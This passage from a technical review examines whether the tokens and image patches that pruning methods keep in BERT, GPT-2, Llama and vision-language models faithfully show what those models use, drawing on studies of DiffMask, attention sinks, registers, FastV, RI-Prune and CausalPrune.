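The shape of the selection may be part of the reason. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated for a 2026 workshop), Song, Cha and Seo removed half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs and retrained. Accuracy was 71.0% when they removed random pixels and 28.2% when they removed a random rectangle, although neither choice used information about a model. They then blurred the importance maps from various methods, which makes the removed areas more compact. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it improved the average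 ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons.

They also give a small example that shows why this is possible. An input has two coin tosses, and the label always equals the first. A model-dependent explanation sometimes ranks the first toss highest and sometimes the second. A fixed rule that always ranks the first toss highest ignores the model, yet it gets a better ROAR score because removing the first toss always destroys the information about the label.

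Song and colleagues tested only images and note that text may behave differently. But YOFO's selections also have a typical shape, because the contiguity penalty favors unbroken phrases. Its retraining test, like a deletion test, therefore needs random unbroken phrases as a control. One could also train the new BERT to reproduce YOFO's predictions, including its mistakes, instead of the correct ratings. That would measure how well YOFO's decisions can be predicted from the kept words. It still wouldn't show that YOFO used those words, since a new model could recover the same decision from a word that YOFO ignored.

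## What trained models keep, and why they keep it

A pruner keeps positions, and a position can be useful for something other than its own word or image patch. DiffMask's two variants help separate these cases, because one masks words in the input and the other masks hidden states inside the network.

### Words and positions in BERT

De Cao and colleagues calculated the average number of layers for which the probes kept each kind of token in their 12-layer sentiment model. When masking inputs, the probes could drop determiners, pronouns and punctuation but had to keep adjectives and nouns. They kept words for more layers if people had labelled them strongly positive or negative. They could also drop CLS and SEP, the marker that BERT adds at the end of a text, but when they masked hidden states instead, CLS and SEP were the most important positions.

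Trained models keep CLS because the classifier uses its last hidden state. No classifier uses SEP, but De Cao and colleagues suggest that the model collects information about the sentence at SEP through self-attention. If so, a pruner would be right to keep SEP, but a reader would learn nothing about the review from seeing it among the kept tokens.

Another possible reason is that SEP partly serves as a place to put unneeded attention. Brunner and colleagues found that part of BERT's heavy attention to this marker has no effect on an attention head's output. DiffMask's result doesn't settle the matter. Its replacement vector is the same for every text, so if any fixed vector would do at SEP, the probes could have masked it. But that vector also replaces every other masked state in the layer, which may make it a poor substitute for SEP. One test would be to swap SEP's state in a middle layer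 for its state from a review of the opposite sentiment. If the prediction moves towards the other review's sentiment, the position was storing something about the text.

The sentiment model could do without punctuation, but in the 24-layer question-answering model it was the most important part of speech, and the probes usually dropped it only after layer 17. De Cao and colleagues think that it matters there because it marks where sentences end. The probes therefore don't drop the same kinds of words in every model.

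They dropped conjunctions and prepositions almost at once. De Cao and colleagues attribute this to BERT's pre-training, which taught it to fill in missing words, since a missing preposition is easy to guess. On that account, the model may well use the "at" in "practiced at Stanford University", but it can reconstruct the word when the mask removes it. An input mask can drop a word because it is predictable, even if the model uses it.

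The tokens dropped late are more informative. In the question about where the Broncos practised, the probes discarded the Santa Clara Marriott, a wrong candidate answer, only after 13 to 16 layers. Averaged over the layers, the probes kept the question, the word for practising in both sentences, and all the names that could have been the answer. A list taken from the last layer would leave out the rejected candidates, and so most of the evidence that the model had compared several. This is a single example, but across the dataset the share of hidden states that the model can do without also rises steeply at layers 13 and 14.

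Even when the probes keep "the", they may do so because of the context information held at its position rather than the word itself. The probes dropped fewer hidden states at layers 2 and 3 than at the embeddings and layer 1. De Cao and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that frequent words such as determiners accumulate information from their context.

### Attention sinks and borrowed patches

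Models that write from left to right attend heavily to the first token, even though its state can't contain anything about the text that follows. Each position in these models receives information only from earlier ones.

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) had models process long texts with only the most recent tokens in memory. The predictions collapsed once the first tokens fell out of memory, and recovered when the first four were put back. Replacing those four with line breaks worked almost as well, which suggests that the models needed some tokens at the start of the text but that it hardly mattered which ones.

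Their explanation is that attention weights must sum to one, so a head with no relevant token to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere. The first tokens are available to every later position, and a token that receives this spare weight is called an attention sink. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.90 and two other words 0.06 and 0.04. If a pruner removes the first token, the softmax gives the two words 0.60 and 0.40. Even when the sink itself adds little to the head's output, removing it makes the other two words contribute ten times as much.

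The attention sink complicates both of the usual ways to measure importance. It gets the most attention, and deleting it can do great damage to the model's predictions, so an attention score and a deletion test may both mark the first word of a document as crucial even if the model did not base its answer on that word.

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found a related pattern in image models. A small share of patches had vectors far longer than the rest, mostly in plain areas that looked like their surroundings. Simple classifiers trained on these long vectors showed that they held less information than ordinary patches' vectors about the patch's own position and pixels, but more about what the whole image showed. When they trained the models with a few extra tokens that stood for no part of the image, the long vectors no longer appeared among the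 patches.

The network apparently used uninformative patches as storage. A pruner could therefore keep a patch of sky because it holds a description of the dog, and a map of kept patches would make the sky itself look important.

### Dropping words while a model writes

The pruners in earlier sections process a complete text and drop tokens as it passes through the layers. *Dynamic Context Pruning for Efficient and Interpretable Autoregressive Transformers* (Anagnostidis, Pavllo and colleagues, 2023) describes a pruner for GPT-2, which writes one token at a time and keeps its earlier computations in memory. With this pruner, each new token can remove earlier ones from that memory.

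In every layer, token $n$ gets a small query vector $q_n$ and each earlier token $j$ a small key vector $k_j$, both with $r$ numbers. Whether token $i$ can still attend to token $j$ depends on

$$I_{i,j} = \prod_{n=j+1}^{i} \sigma\!\left(\frac{q_n \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{r}} + \beta\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a learned number for the layer and $\sigma$ is a version of the sigmoid that can reach exactly 0. Because the formula is a product, one 0 from any later token removes token $j$ for good, and the token that triggers the drop can't attend to $j$ either. The model adds $\log I_{i,j}$ to the ordinary attention score, so a value of 0 leaves no attention at all. Training starts with a soft $\sigma$ and gradually sharpens it, and the finished model uses a plain yes-or-no step. The loss combines the usual error in predicting the next token with a penalty on the average $I$.

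Suppose the text is "The film is dull. The leads shine." and the first full stop removes "film" at layer 5. From the full stop on, no token can attend to "film" at layer 5, but "is" and "dull" may already have done so. Later words may still attend to it at layer 6, because each layer drops tokens separately. Anagnostidis and colleagues tried making a drop apply to all higher layers, but this worked less well. The smallest version of GPT-2 therefore has 12 sets of kept words, one for each layer, and they can change with every token it generates.

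The method saves a lot of memory. With 1,000 tokens of context, the model could drop about 80% of them and still predict the next token as well as an ordinary GPT-2 with the same fine-tuning. It also predicted better than two fixed attention patterns that drop as many tokens, one of which keeps only the most recent tokens.

The claim to interpretability rests on looking at what the model drops. Punctuation triggers most of the dropping, which Anagnostidis and colleagues say matches the intuition that details within a sentence matter less once the sentence is over. That may be right, but the full stop could also have taken in the sentence's content at layers where it didn't drop those words, and later words could get that content from the full stop. The model would then still depend on the sentence. Deleting the sentence from the text and comparing the next predictions would help to show which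 explanation is right.

They also joined three unrelated passages, about Lebanon, motorcycles and a Greek dance tune, and found that the model largely dropped each passage when the next one began, most clearly in layers 7 to 10. This comes closer to a real test, because we know in advance that the earlier passages are of little use. But a model that dropped nearly everything at the end of any paragraph would show the same pattern. Three consecutive paragraphs from one article would have been a good control, because a model that drops text when the subject changes should keep more of the earlier paragraphs.

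Anagnostidis and colleagues also froze GPT-2 and trained only the parts that decide which tokens to drop. At the same rates of dropping, perplexity (which is higher when a model predicts text less well) rose by an average of 9.285. The fine-tuned network had learned to work with a shrinking memory, so its choices are weak evidence about which tokens an ordinary GPT-2 uses.

### Saliency as a teacher for larger models

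Tao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Saliency-driven Dynamic Token Pruning for Large Language Models*, froze the language model's weights in their experiments with Llama 2, Mistral and BLOOM models of about seven billion parameters. Like AdapLeR, their method trains small networks to imitate a gradient-based saliency score. It then drops the lowest-scoring tenth of the remaining tokens at each of ten stages, leaving about 35% of the original tokens ($0.9^{10}$).

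Pruning depends only on the order of the scores, so one part of the training loss compares tokens in pairs. If saliency ranks one token above another, the pair adds $\log(1 + e^{-d})$ to the loss, where $d$ is the small network's score for the higher-ranked token minus its score for the other. When the scores differ by 2, the pair adds 0.13 if the network has the order right and 2.13 if it has the order wrong.

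The explanation can't be better than the saliency score it copies, except by luck. The printed formula multiplies the gradient by the input. If the product is an ordinary dot product, the score is the signed kind that Bastings and colleagues found unreliable on BERT. Tao and colleagues apply it to hidden states in a different kind of model, so the failure may not carry over. Planting a shortcut in the prompts could test whether it does.

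The method also keeps some tokens regardless of their score. It always keeps the first four, following Xiao and colleagues' work, and the most recent 10% of the text. In a 4,000-token prompt, that is 404 of the roughly 1,400 tokens left at the end. If these tokens count towards the quota, more than a quarter of the remaining tokens are there because of a rule that people wrote.

Tao and colleagues mainly report task scores, speed and memory, but one of their comparisons is close to a test of whether early layers use the dropped words. They compared their method with LLMLingua-2, which deletes words from the prompt before the language model processes it. The scores below are from LongBench, a set of tasks with long inputs, with both methods compressing by the same amount on average.

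| Task | Full prompt | Dropped between layers | Deleted from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 53.7 | 54.0 | 33.9 |
| Learning from a few examples | 67.0 | 62.7 | 52.3 |
| Questions on several documents | 29.9 | 27.7 | 30.6 |
| Overall average | 42.3 | 39.8 | 35.2 |

Tao and colleagues' method did better than LLMLingua-2 on code, perhaps because every token goes through the first layers and can pass information to other tokens before it is dropped. But the two methods also drop different tokens, and LLMLingua-2 did slightly better on questions about several documents. To separate the effect of timing from the effect of token choice, one could delete from the prompt exactly the tokens that Tao and colleagues' method drops later, then run the model again.

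### The kinds of patch that survive

Recent work on pruning has focused on vision-language models, which turn an image into hundreds or thousands of patch tokens and pass them to a language model along with a question. *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examined which patches survive in one such model, LLaVA-1.5-7B.

EmbedLens sorts image patches by comparing their vectors with each other and with the language model's word vectors. The largest group, called dead tokens, has vectors that are nearly identical to each other and hardly change from image to image. Two other groups are called sinks. One comes from the vision encoder and has unusually long vectors, and the other forms inside the language model. The remaining patches, called alive, carry most of the information specific to the image.

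FastV keeps the patches that receive the most attention at an early layer of the language model. It tended to keep sinks on every task, even though its attention scores depend partly on the question. DART, which drops near-duplicates of a few reference patches, also tended to keep sinks. DivPrune, which is designed to keep the most varied set of patches, dropped more of the sinks and dead tokens. A sink kept by FastV is poor evidence of what visual information the model received, because the average vectors of sinks from the vision encoder were nearly the same across images. Their cosine similarity was 0.9994, compared with 0.8572 for alive patches.

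That number seems to conflict with Darcet and colleagues' finding that long vectors contain information about the whole image, since that information should differ between images. Both can be true if a few very large components are the same in every image and dominate the cosine, while smaller components contain the information about the image. The encoders also differ, so the patches may not have the same function in both.

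Kim, Lim and colleagues then protected one group at a time from pruning while still keeping half of the patches overall. Protecting alive patches improved the average score by 1.1% to 1.3% for all three pruners. Protecting dead tokens changed it by +0.09% for FastV, −0.10% for DART and +0.93% for DivPrune. If dead tokens were useless, protecting them should have lowered the score, because they took places from other patches. The effects are small and come from one model, and Kim, Lim and colleagues warn against concluding that dead tokens have a causal function. The results still count against the simpler view that a patch matters only for what it depicts.

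Nalmpantis and colleagues' VISION DIFFMASK is less prone to this problem because it masks patches in the input. Information that the network would only store in a patch of sky later is therefore no reason to keep that patch. However, the method also can't show where that information goes.

### Do the kept patches cause the answer?

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *RI-Prune*, put this question directly to pruners based on attention, using questions that require a model to compare several images. They measured each patch in two ways. Let $\ell$ be the score, or logit, that the model gives to the correct answer before it turns scores into probabilities. Then

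$$\text{Leave-One-In} = \ell(\text{only this patch}) - \ell(\text{no patches})$$

$$\text{Leave-One-Deletion} = \ell(\text{all patches}) - \ell(\text{all but this one})$$

"No patches" here means replacing all the patch vectors with zeros. The total value of the patches each pruner kept was compared with that of a random selection of the same size. With 4.6% of the patches left, FastV and VisionZip, another attention-based method, were only slightly better than random.

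The measures have weaknesses that matter for this conclusion. Suppose two patches show the same red car, and the logit for "red" is 1 without any patches and 4 with either or both. Each patch scores 3 by the first measure, for a total of 6, although together they raise the logit by only 3. Each scores 0 by the second, although removing both would lower the logit by 3. In images, where neighbouring patches often repeat each other, the sum of the scores can differ greatly from the effect of the whole selection. A patch that raised the logits of all the answer options equally would also get a high score without making the correct answer more probable. Replacing patches with zeros also gives the model an input unlike its training data.

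Attention does somewhat better when judged by accuracy. On Qwen2.5-VL, with the same share of patches (4.6%) kept, average accuracy over four sets of multi-image questions was 40.1 for random selection, 44.9 for FastV and 46.8 for VisionZip. The full model scored 63.1. Lee and colleagues' method, which doesn't use attention, reached 50.7. Attention therefore picks out useful patches, but it recovers less than a third of the accuracy that random selection loses.

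Part of the trouble is image order, since the first and last images received too much attention and those in the middle too little. A patch can therefore be kept because its image came first. An easy test of any explanation based on attention would be to move the same image to the middle of the sequence and check whether the pruner still keeps the patch.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *CausalPrune* to score each patch by its causal effect, the change in the model's output when a mask vector replaces the patch. Their motivating example is a question about the colour of a red car in a photograph of a beach. They argue that other methods may keep the beach because cars and beaches often occur together in the training data, although the beach is irrelevant to the answer.

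The example conflates what is relevant to the question with what the model uses. If the model has learned to rely on the beach, the beach patches affect its output. An accurate causal score should therefore rate them highly, and a faithful explanation would include them, even if that looks odd.

They also present a theorem that a patch's average attention equals its causal effect plus a bias. As printed, it can't hold in general, because multiplying the model's last set of weights by ten would make every causal effect ten times larger but leave the attention and the bias term unchanged. The weaker claim, that attention is not a measure of causal effect, doesn't depend on the theorem.

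Measuring the real effect of removing each patch would take a separate run per patch, so Zheng and colleagues estimate it from the gradient times the patch vector, with a correction for associations between patches and words. Most of the benefit seems to come from the gradient. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the gradient score alone averaged 62.0 and the complete method 63.2. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 128 of 1,296 patches kept, the complete method scored 73.9 and FastV 66.2, compared with 83.2 for the full model. These results show that the method prunes well. The main experiments compare accuracy, so they don't show that the scores are causal. That would require comparing the scores with the measured effects of removing patches.

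Their most useful idea for understanding which tokens a pruner keeps or drops is to split a token's effect into the part that travels through its own position and the part that travels through others. In the two-layer "not good" model, the effect of "not" on the final value of CLS is −3. After the first layer, −1.33 of this travels through the position of "not" and −1.67 through the other two positions. Dropping the position of "not" at that point can remove only the −1.33.

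CausalPrune scores each position at each layer by multiplying two quantities: how strongly the output responds to the position's hidden state, and how much that state would change without the position's own patch. The second quantity would be low for a position that mainly holds information from other patches, however much the output depended on it. CausalPrune combines this layer score with its overall gradient score, but it could still drop such a position and lose the information it holds.

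Replacing the whole hidden state avoids that problem, because it removes everything the position holds, regardless of where it came from. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) applies this technique, called activation patching, layer by layer. It replaces the states of all the image tokens, all the text tokens or both with average values and measures how the answers change. This can show at which layer the image positions as a group stop affecting the answers. Finding out which patches mattered would require replacing them in smaller groups, because replacing them one at a time would miss the second copy of the red car.
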